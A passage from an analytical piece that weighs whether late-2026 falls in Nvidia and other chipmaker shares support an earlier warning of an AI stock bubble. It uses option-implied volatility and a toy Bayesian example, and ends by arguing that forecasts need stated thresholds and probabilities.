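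The causes of Nvidia's 7.81% fall on 4 December are harder to separate. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links the fall to a report that the filing would be late, but also describes investors' concern about OpenAI's missed revenue target. Nvidia fell about as much as its rivals. AMD and Broadcom each fell almost 8% and Intel fell 7%, according to Deutscher, and none of them had missed a filing deadline.

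This comparison could understate the damage if Nvidia's troubles pulled the others down, since investors often sell chipmakers together. The further 3.5% fall in Nvidia's shares that evening, after it confirmed the delay, is a slightly cleaner measure. *Nvidia Sinks 7% on Delayed 10-Q* (Hanson, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were down 7% and AMD's 6% on Monday 7 December. At that price, Nvidia cost less than 10 times its forecast profit, compared with 26 times in May.

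Anthropic's shares rose 4% on 4 December, so investors were not abandoning everything connected with AI. The rise makes sense if they thought Anthropic was taking business from OpenAI.

### Two companies and seven months

Nvidia's 37% fall is weak evidence that the warning in May was right, because its shares are so volatile that falls this large aren't very rare. In May, option prices implied a typical move of about 44% over a year, or 32% over six and a half months. If returns followed a bell curve, the chance of a fall at least this large in that time was about one in ten, even if the shares had been fairly priced. Palantir's 32% gain by early November was smaller than its typical move over half a year, about 38%.

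A toy example shows how little the two prices can settle. Suppose an investor thought in May that there was an even chance that AI shares were in a bubble, and gave these odds (which are invented):

| What happened | Chance if there was a bubble | Chance if there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia fell by more than a third | 25% | 10% |
| Palantir rose by about a third | 10% | 20% |

Nvidia's fall is 2.5 times as likely if there is a bubble than if there isn't, and Palantir's rise is half as likely. Together they multiply the odds of a bubble by 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the investor's belief in one should rise from 50% to about 56%. Counting only Nvidia would have raised it to 71%, making the warning look much stronger than it was, and counting only Palantir would have made it look much weaker.

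The multiplication is valid only if the companies are independent, and they aren't, because news about AI affects both. The odds are also guesses, and different guesses would give a different answer. Two share prices would amount to proof only if the odds were very lopsided.

Williams's forecast is also difficult to score because he didn't say how far prices would fall or by when. If Nvidia's shares had stayed at their October record, he could have said that the bubble hadn't burst yet. He can still cite November's fall even if the shares double next year. A forecast that Nvidia would close below $150 by the end of 2026, with a stated probability, would have been much more useful. Researchers could compare hundreds of such forecasts with what happened, choosing the companies before anyone knew which shares would fall.
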